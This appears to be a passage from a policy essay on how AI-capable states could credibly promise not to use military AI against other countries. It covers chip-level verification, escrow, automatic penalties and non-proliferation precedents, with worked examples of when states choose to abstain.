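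| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 63% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 95% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | about 95% |

These figures assume that inspectors find every alteration in the chips they examine. If they missed half, the 63% would fall to 39%. Sampling works best against schemes that need many altered chips, such as training a forbidden model. Copying a finished model out of the protected system might take only one, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. Aarne and Petrie therefore combine sampling with the other factory checks.

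### What exists in late 2026

No working prototype of the full flexHEG design appears to be public. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Meeting that date now looks very unlikely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. It placed on-chip counting of operations among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype.

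Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne's own estimate for processors built into the chip is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker. A modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a server, though an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would store a digital fingerprint of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matched. Cankaya and colleagues think a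 small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, but do not report having built one.

Governments have shown more interest in tracking where chips are. The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect illegal diversion. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

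Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Chip Security Act cleared the last committee stage for joining the annual defence bill in early December 2026, though Congress had not yet passed the bill. The committee text of March 2026 gave the government up to a year to impose the requirement and let officials choose "periodic" inspections over electronic tracking. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move smuggled chips before a predictable visit. She says she has no legal training, but the objection is sensible.

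The act would do little for the recipient of an assurance. It would help Washington find American chips abroad, but give foreign governments no information about chips in the United States. Washington could also more easily monitor an outside state that hosted American chips.

Even perfect chips would prove nothing about computers the giver had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Satellites, for example, may miss data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts. The giver could therefore publish honest proofs from its declared data centres while training a targeting system in an undeclared one.

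### Escrow, automatic degradation and shared defences

A government that backs its promise by placing property in escrow with a third party could wait to get the property back and then attack, as Patell and Guest point out. They suggest depositing something the government can use without ever getting it back. For example, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and operate them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

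The recipient would know where the chips were, and the host could count them. But a state strong enough to overrun the recipient might also be strong enough to take back the chips. In the earlier example, a strong neighbour would gain 40 by breaking its promise and lose 4. A deposit worth more than 36 would make breaking the promise unprofitable if the neighbour were sure to lose the deposit. If the neighbour had a 30% chance of recovering the chips by force, the deposit would have to be worth more than about 51. No such arrangement on military AI is publicly known, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept one today.

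Automatic degradation would penalise a giver that struck first, without relying on a host's willingness to act. Sensors would detect the strike and trigger a device that cut power to the giver's military data centres or locked its weapons for a fixed period. The recipient would need access to the device to know that it worked, and the giver would worry that an enemy could fake the signal and disable its defences. An override would reduce that danger, but would also let the giver escape the penalty. The giver could also build new weapons that were not connected to the device.

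The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant in the deal reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. The penalty was legally automatic but still depended on governments to apply it, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. A power switch would work without such cooperation, and for that reason few armed forces would install one.

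A positive assurance might include defensive equipment, which would also reduce what the giver could gain by attacking the recipient. The recipient could see and test the equipment, but the giver would know its weak points and might have kept a way to switch it off.

Patell and Guest consider a related idea called active shields, which are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A giver would need to convert much of its arsenal, because a few shields would not reassure anyone if thousands of ordinary weapons remained. The giver might also cause the shields to detect an attack that had not happened. A simpler restriction, which existing drones can already use, would disable a drone whenever it entered a protected country's airspace. This would require only the drone's location, though false navigation signals could make that location wrong. The recipient would also need proof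 that the giver had not removed the restriction, and no method exists for proving this to a foreign government for an entire fleet.

### What a state without inspectors can check

An outside state with no intelligence service can still read laws, watch appointments, buy commercial satellite images and use other people's research. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how Epoch AI, a research institute, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search could find more. It also linked 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Such research would help an outside state challenge a giver that declared too few data centres, but would not show what the chips were doing.

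Hardware guarantees could be unusually useful to a state outside the agreement, because checking a digital signature takes only an ordinary computer. The state giving the assurance could publish its signed statements for anyone to check. The outside state would still have to trust the chips, with no inspector in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest a design in which two rival blocs each supply a processor, and the chip locks if the two disagree. A country in neither bloc could trust the result unless the blocs colluded. For example, a chip with American and Chinese processors would reassure Kenya unless the United States and China had agreed to exempt themselves.

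Observer status would give an outside state access to the agreement's institutions. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons invites non-members to its meetings, and Germany and Norway have attended even though they belong to NATO. Observers can read documents and ask awkward questions in public, but they cannot vote. In an AI agreement, they would probably not see confidential inspection results. An observer should at least have the right to file a complaint and receive a written answer, so that it does not need a party to complain on its behalf.

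A neutral inspectorate could check compliance more thoroughly than the outsider, because it could enter data centres that the outsider cannot. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects some facilities in India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an agency can work with states outside a treaty. An AI inspectorate would have to examine the state that gave the assurance, for the outsider's benefit, and that state would have to allow it. Staffing the inspectorate would also be difficult, since many of the people who understand these systems work for companies in AI-capable states.

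Governments can obstruct inspectors even when they come from neutral countries. After the Korean War, officers from Switzerland, Sweden, Poland and Czechoslovakia monitored ports in both Koreas to prevent a military build-up. They faced obstruction and disagreed among themselves, and their inspections ended in 1956. An AI inspectorate should therefore have to announce whenever a government turns it away.

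If the giver refuses both observers and a neutral inspectorate, an outside state should at least ask for regular published reports. A statement that the giver has complied would add little to the original promise, so the reports should list the sites inspectors visited, how many chips they found compared with the number registered, and which requests the giver refused. Military secrecy will limit the detail, but even a chip count alone would let outsiders compare one year with the next and ask, for example, why the total had fallen by 5,000.

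The table ranks the measures from most to least visible to an outside state without inspectors. The ratings are rough judgements. Cost includes the freedom of action the giver would lose.

| Measure | Visibility to outsiders | Cost to the giver | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval for attacks | High, except for covert action | Medium | Weaker laws exist |
| Military directive | High for the text, low for secret orders | Low | A directive exists, but without the promise |
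| Chips in escrow abroad | High if the host reports on them | High | Technically possible, but no known arrangement |
| Appointments of restrained officials | Medium | Low | Possible now |
| Model specification | Medium for public models, low for military ones | Low | Specifications exist, but reliable obedience does not |
| Shared defensive equipment | Medium, because hidden flaws are hard to find | Medium | Equipment exists |
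| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Medium with published proofs, otherwise low | High | Some components exist, but the full system is years away |
| Active shields | Low without inspection | High | Speculative, apart from simple geographic limits |
| Automatic degradation | Low until something triggers it | Very high | Speculative |
| Limits on secret programmes | Low | Low to medium | Possible now through new rules |

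## How outside states' choices change the value of an assurance

Two countries can gain very different amounts from the same promise, backed by the same chips in escrow. Much depends on what they and other outside states do. Each state chooses whether to abstain from the restricted weapons and whether to join the agreement, and those strong in AI also choose whether to make promises themselves. The numbers in the calculations below are invented for illustration.

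### Abstaining or building

Suppose an outside state must choose between relying on an assurance and building its own military AI, which would forfeit the assurance. Let q be the chance that the giver keeps its promise, as the outside state judges it. If the giver breaks the promise, the abstaining state faces an attack with probability a. If the state builds, it must pay k, but the probability of an attack falls to b because it can defend itself better. An attack costs it L. Assuming that a kept promise removes the risk altogether, the state does better to abstain when:

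(1 − q)aL < k + bL

With a = 0.10, b = 0.04, k = 2 and L = 100, the state's expected loss from building is 6, made up of 2 for the weapons and 4 for the remaining risk. Its expected loss from abstaining is 10 if the promise is worthless and 0 if the promise is certain to be kept. The two losses are equal when q is 0.4, so the state should abstain if it thinks the giver is more than 40% likely to keep its word. This holds even at 45%, when the state thinks the giver is more likely to break the promise than keep it.

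The assurance changes only some states' decisions. Without it, a country that faced a 5% risk of attack would lose 5 on average, less than the cost of building, so it would abstain anyway. The assurance would still benefit that country, cutting its expected loss from 5 to 1.5 at q = 0.7, but the giver would get no extra restraint in return.

The threshold for q also moves a good deal when other assumptions change.

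| Change to the example | q must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 |
| Building costs 0.5, because drones have become cheaper | 0.55 |
| A kept promise still leaves a 4% risk of attack by other means | 0.67 |
| Building cuts the risk of attack to 1% | 0.7 |

The risk of attack by other means is probably the most important of these for military AI, because most possible promises cover only one kind of weapon or target. A narrow promise has to be more believable than a broad one to persuade the same state to abstain.

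### When a neighbour arms

Promising restraint is less risky for the giver when most outside states abstain from autonomous weapons. If none of the protected states has these weapons, the giver can manage without using its own against them. The main danger is that one of them has a hidden arsenal. Suppose the giver would lose 20 by meeting such an arsenal unprepared. In a war with any protected state, its expected loss from the promise is 2 if it thinks one in ten of them has a hidden arsenal, and 0.2 if it thinks one in a hundred does. A giver with few opponents armed with autonomous weapons also needs fewer of its own, which makes its promise easier to believe because the giver would be less able to break it.

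One state can undo much of this by arming. Suppose a neighbour of the recipient buys attack drones, which adds a 5% risk that it will attack. The recipient could cut that risk to 1% by building its own weapons. Its expected loss is now 10(1 − q) + 5 if it abstains and 7 if it builds. It should abstain only if q exceeds 0.8, twice the old threshold, although the giver has done nothing wrong. If another neighbour arms in the same way, the expected loss is at least 10 from abstaining and 8 from building, so the recipient builds even if it trusts the giver completely.

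If the giver responds to the state that armed by building more autonomous weapons, it can also use them against the states that still abstain, so those states have reason to lower their estimate of q.

In his 2010 paper *Security Assurances*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf cites T.V. Paul's conclusion that most states that sought nuclear weapons were responding to regional threats rather than to the two superpowers. Knopf infers that countries with dangerous neighbours will mainly want positive assurances, while non-aligned countries in calmer regions will care more about negative ones. The example is consistent with this, since the threshold for q would return to 0.4 if the giver supplied air defences that cut the risk from the first neighbour's drones to 1%.

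### Staying out of the agreement

A state that abstains must still decide whether to join. Suppose the agreement's members think a promise to them has a 0.9 chance of holding, because it is in a treaty with inspectors, while a promise to outsiders has a 0.6 chance. With aL still at 10, a member's expected loss is 1 and an outsider's is 4, so joining gains a state 3 units of protection. If the burden of inspections, fees and paperwork is 2, the state should join. But if the giver raised outsiders' q to 0.8 by strengthening its promise to them, joining would gain only 1, and the state would do better to stay out. If outsiders had the same protection as members, protection would give no reason to join.

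The free-riding objection is that outsiders would enjoy a benefit that members pay for. MIRI's governance team says in its post on countries outside its proposed agreement that even a harmless outsider is a burden, because members have to monitor it, and that this discourages other states from joining while the coalition is small. A large group of protected outsiders could leave a few members paying for inspections that benefit everyone.

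The objection is weaker when protection depends on abstention. An outsider that gives up the restricted weapons avoids the costs of inspection and administration, which may be substantial, but it meets the agreement's most important requirement for members. The objection is much stronger if the outsider only claims to abstain and refuses to let anyone check.

Some states also have little choice about joining. Taiwan cannot join most UN treaties because most governments do not recognise it as a state, although its factories make nearly all the leading AI chips. If a country has two rival governments, the members may not accept either one's signature. MIRI itself expects small countries to hesitate, because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity. Other governments could join but won't, perhaps because they value non-alignment or think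 the agreement favours the strong, and their people are just as vulnerable to a drone attack.

Cold War Sweden was a protected outsider of this sort. It stayed out of NATO and explored building nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s before giving up the idea. *Security Assurances and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2009), a report on a workshop Knopf organised, describes the historian Thomas Jonter's search of the archives for a rumoured secret American guarantee to Sweden. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever officially gave one, but he thinks informal hints from American to Swedish officers may have led the Swedish government to expect help. Jim Wirtz, who discussed Jonter's paper, thought Sweden might not even have needed hints, because its location made it safe to assume that NATO would respond to a Soviet attack. Sweden was arguably free-riding on NATO, but the United States also benefited,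 because it wanted Sweden not to have nuclear weapons. Jonter thinks the expectation of help was one important reason Sweden decided against them.

Deliberately giving outsiders a weaker promise also has a drawback that the simple comparison omits. In the earlier example, a state with one armed neighbour abstains only if q exceeds 0.8, so a member with a q of 0.9 would abstain, while an outsider with a q of 0.6 would build. The weaker promise would preserve the incentive to join but fail in the regions where abstention was hardest to maintain. It would also be an ugly policy, because a government that lets others believe it might attack them unless they sign is threatening them.

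There are better ways to reward membership. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and having richer members share costs and provide technical help. Wasil and colleagues found the same approach in older agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry. If computing access were worth 3 to a state, it would replace the whole incentive in the example, and the giver could make its promise to abstaining outsiders as reliable as possible. Some gap would probably remain, because a treaty with inspectors is easier to trust than a declaration.

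Rewarding states for abstaining can also encourage bluffing. Knopf's 2010 paper cites Ariel Levite's suggestion that some states, such as Italy, may have hinted at an interest in nuclear weapons to get closer to an ally, without ever meaning to build them. A government might likewise announce an autonomous weapons programme to be rewarded for stopping it. Offering the same assurance to every abstaining state would reduce the incentive to bluff.

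### Holdouts

The calculations so far mostly concern a single giver, but an outside state may have several AI-capable states to fear. Suppose two of them each pose a 4% risk of attack and another poses a 2% risk, making 10% in total. Only the least dangerous gives an assurance, and the outside state puts its q at 0.9. That state's share of the risk falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the total falls from 10% to 8.2%. (Adding the percentages slightly overstates the chance of at least one attack. The exact figures are about 9.7% and 8.0%.)

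Even a perfect promise from the least dangerous state could not bring the total below 8%. If one of the more dangerous states gave the only assurance instead, with q again at 0.9, the total would fall to 6.4%. So who makes the promise can matter more than how firmly it is worded. The A Coruña declaration is weak in this respect because neither the United States nor China signed it.

The holdouts also affect whether the outside state abstains. In the example, building still leaves it 6 worse off, so it will abstain only if its total risk is below 6%.

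| Who gives an assurance | Risk if the outside state abstains | Its better choice | Its gain from the assurances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | Build | None |
| The 2% state | 8.2% | Build | None |
| The 2% state and one 4% state | 4.6% | Abstain | 1.4 |
| All three | 1% | Abstain | 5 |

The assurance from the least dangerous state is worth nothing by itself here, because the outside state forfeits it by building weapons to face the other two. Once one of the more dangerous states also gives an assurance, both become valuable, which is a good argument for giving assurances jointly. But if every AI-capable state waits for the others to give an assurance, none will give one. A single assurance also still helps an outside state that would have abstained anyway.

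A holdout can also weaken the assurances other states have given. If a rival refuses all limits and pulls ahead, a state that gave an assurance may be more tempted to break it. If q fell from 0.9 to 0.5 for that reason, the total risk would rise from 8.2% to 9%.

The share of risk that comes from each government will differ greatly from one recipient to another. A promise from China would mean much more to Vietnam than one from France, while Cuba would care mainly about a promise from the United States. A particular country would therefore learn very little from the number of governments that have given assurances.

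### Evidence from seven countries

These calculations assume that governments respond to assurances. The best-known attempt to find out whether they do is *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2012 book edited by Knopf. According to Edwards's review, the book treats Libya, Ukraine and Sweden as successes and Iran and North Korea as failures. The other two cases, South Korea and Japan, are about reassuring allies.

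Libya is the case most relevant to a negative assurance. Wyn Bowen concluded at the workshop that the American promise not to seek regime change was essential to Gaddafi's decision, along with a positive assurance from Britain. According to Sherman Garnett, assurances also played a major part in Ukraine, but only because they came with diplomacy and economic incentives.

North Korea had lost the protection of the Soviet Union and China before the United States offered it a negative assurance during the six-party talks of the 2000s. The offer did not stop its nuclear programme, and John Park thought that only a larger package had a chance. Iran had received few assurances since its revolution. James Walsh doubted that more would have helped, because Iran's leaders worried more about an uprising at home than about an invasion, and national pride also drove the programme. An assurance would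 do little for a government with such motives, since it is meant for states that build weapons because they fear attack.

Knopf found that assurances appeared very effective in some cases, made little difference in others, and were unlikely to be decisive by themselves. The states with the worst security problems were the most likely to ask for assurances and the hardest to convince. In the calculation, these states have high a and low q, a combination that leads them to build.

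Alliance guarantees mattered more in the cases than negative assurances did, but Knopf warned that this could easily result from the workshop's choice of cases. Bruno Tertrais tried to avoid that problem by surveying nearly every country that had considered or completed a nuclear weapons programme. He found that defence pacts with a nuclear-armed ally had discouraged proliferation, while vague or multilateral promises of help made little difference and negative assurances had little impact. This is the most direct evidence available on negative assurances, but Tertrais called his assessment preliminary and covered each country only briefly.

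"Success" meant that the recipient gave up its weapons or programme, whether or not the other side later kept its promises. By that measure Libya and Ukraine remain successes, although the United States helped to overthrow Gaddafi and Russia invaded Ukraine. Later governments have seen both outcomes and have probably lowered their estimates of q. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) uses Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran to argue that nuclear disarmament now rewards states that build weapons and endangers those that comply.

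Hoffman argues in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* that the collapse of the Budapest Memorandum should end the use of assurances against proliferation. But he also points out that Belarus and Kazakhstan struck the identical bargain on the same day. Russia has not invaded either of them. Belarus proves little because it is a close Russian ally, but Kazakhstan has lived beside a much stronger neighbour for three decades without being attacked. Ukraine alone is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often such promises fail, although Russia may have had no wish to attack Kazakhstan, with or without the promise.

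### What the statistics measure

Knopf's 2010 paper describes three studies that compared many countries, all of which found that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state made a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant only in some versions of each study's model, and it was smaller than the effects of a country's wealth and technology or of the threats it faced. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines statistics with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concludes more firmly that guarantees significantly reduce proliferation among their recipients.

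South Korea fits that conclusion. It began exploring a bomb after President Nixon announced that Asian allies should do more for their own defence, and the United States stopped the effort with pressure and reassurance. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) take a different approach and reach a compatible result, finding that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees have decided that the bomb is essential to their security.

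Other researchers have found the statistics less convincing. Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) re-examined the variables from earlier studies and found that only a minority explained the pattern of proliferation well, and even fewer helped to predict it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* attributes the weak results partly to the small number of cases and to uncertainty about when nuclear programmes began and ended.

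It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Maria Rost Rublee, whom Knopf cites, suggests that some states strengthened their alliance with a nuclear power after they had already decided against nuclear weapons. And guarantees don't always coincide with restraint. Britain and France built the bomb despite having a nuclear-armed ally, while Argentina, Brazil and South Africa turned away from nuclear weapons without one.

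South Korea's debate over nuclear weapons has since revived, despite the alliance and the American troops in the country. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) reports that President Yoon Suk-yeol brought the debate to the presidential level in 2023, when he spoke of his country's capacity to build nuclear weapons. North Korea was the main cause, but doubts about American protection contributed. An outside state with only a declaration has more reason to doubt its assurance than a formal ally with foreign troops on its soil has to doubt a guarantee.

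### Why alliances are a poor guide to negative assurances

None of the three studies Knopf reviewed measured the effect of negative assurances, and measuring it would be difficult. Kerry Kartchner of the US State Department told the workshop that nearly every country had some form of American assurance, counting alliances and non-proliferation commitments. The general negative assurances went to all qualifying members of the NPT at once, so researchers have hardly any similar countries without a negative assurance to compare. Alliances are easier to compare because some countries have allies and others do not.

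An alliance can also deter attacks from anyone, including holdouts, whereas a negative assurance reduces only the risk from the state that gives it. In the example with three AI-capable states, a negative assurance might remove a fifth of the danger or less. Even if Bleek and Lorber are entirely right, it should have a much smaller effect than an alliance on a country whose main enemy is not the state giving the assurance.

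The measures that make a promise to defend a state believable can conflict with those that make a promise not to attack believable. The United States stationed troops in West Germany and South Korea so that an attacker would have to fight Americans from the start, which made its promise to defend those countries more credible. Troops near an outside state's border would make a promise not to attack that state less credible. Knopf sees a similar tension between nuclear guarantees and negative assurances, because a government that keeps a large arsenal ready to protect its allies may seem insincere when it promises restraint to others. An AI-capable state with a large drone force for defending its allies would have the same difficulty.

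Some of the discouraging findings about alliances don't carry over either. For *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, Sukin surveyed 1,233 people in Britain in spring 2021 about a hypothetical Russian attack on a NATO member, varying how credible the American guarantee seemed. She found little evidence that a credible guarantee replaced the desire for national nuclear weapons. A credible guarantee made respondents fear that the United States would drag them into a nuclear conflict, and it increased their support for investing in Britain's own nuclear forces.

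Britain already has nuclear weapons, and the respondents were ordinary citizens, so the result may not describe how a non-nuclear government would decide. A purely negative assurance should not produce this fear, because the giver promises restraint and is not expected to come to the recipient's defence. Sukin's finding is more relevant to positive assurances about AI, particularly if the promised help included weapons that the giver would control.

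The nuclear record may also make abstention look easier than it would be with AI. Monteiro and Debs argue that a state needs the opportunity to acquire nuclear weapons as well as the will, and most states have never had that opportunity. Many more states could buy armed drones and add software that picks targets. The formula's k is therefore much lower for military AI than for nuclear weapons, and many countries that never had a real choice about nuclear weapons would have one about military AI.

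### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

Other countries have followed the United States in promising to limit anti-satellite missile tests. In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own old satellites and created at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and smash into their target. The State Department encouraged others to follow and called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Anyone with a good radar can see the debris from such a test, but outsiders would find most promises about AI much harder to check.

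Canada joined the ASAT test ban in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October (Arms Control Association, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). By November 2023 the total was 37 states, including the United States (SpacePolicyOnline, *Space Companies Join Movement to Stop Debris-Producing ASAT Tests*). Growth then almost stopped, and in August 2026 the European Union counted 38 states (The Brussels Times, *EU warns of rising threats in space, calls for urgent actions*).

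Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever carried out such tests, so the other 37 states promised not to do something they had never done. In the holdout calculation, their promises removed almost no risk, because nearly all of it came from the four states that had tested, and three of those are still holdouts. The United States also gave up little by making its promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that it has an unusually strong interest in limiting debris because it relies heavily on satellites, and that it had not said since the Cold War that it meant to field a dedicated weapon of this kind. The promise also covers only tests that destroy a satellite, so the United States can still test such missiles against a simulated target.

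The arrangement inherently allowed free-riding, because a cleaner orbit helps every country with satellites, including Russia and China, which would gain nothing more by joining. An assurance on military AI, by contrast, could exclude a state that refused to abstain. But the strongest holdouts need an assurance least, so the threat of exclusion may not persuade them to abstain.

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all countries not to carry out these tests. China and Russia voted no and India abstained. Many governments that supported the resolution never made the pledge, though SpaceNews (2023) reported that a White House official was already trying to get more of them to do so in June 2023. Most of them have no such missile and would have given up nothing. Some may have seen no point in renouncing a weapon they couldn't build, and others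 may have disliked following an American initiative. Pakistan has itself proposed voluntary measures for space, but its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that such measures cannot replace binding obligations or be a precondition for them, according to Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race*.

The sample declaration protects only states that notify the UN Secretary-General. If governments were as slow to send that notice as they have been to make the anti-satellite pledge, most abstaining states would be unprotected, including some that never had the weapons. The declaration should instead cover any state that actually abstains, and use notification only to settle doubtful cases.

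The pledge has not prevented a wider arms race in space. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes several countries speeding up their pursuit of offensive and defensive space capabilities in 2025, and a US plan to base missile interceptors in orbit. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had weapons in orbit to protect its forces. None of this breaks a promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests.
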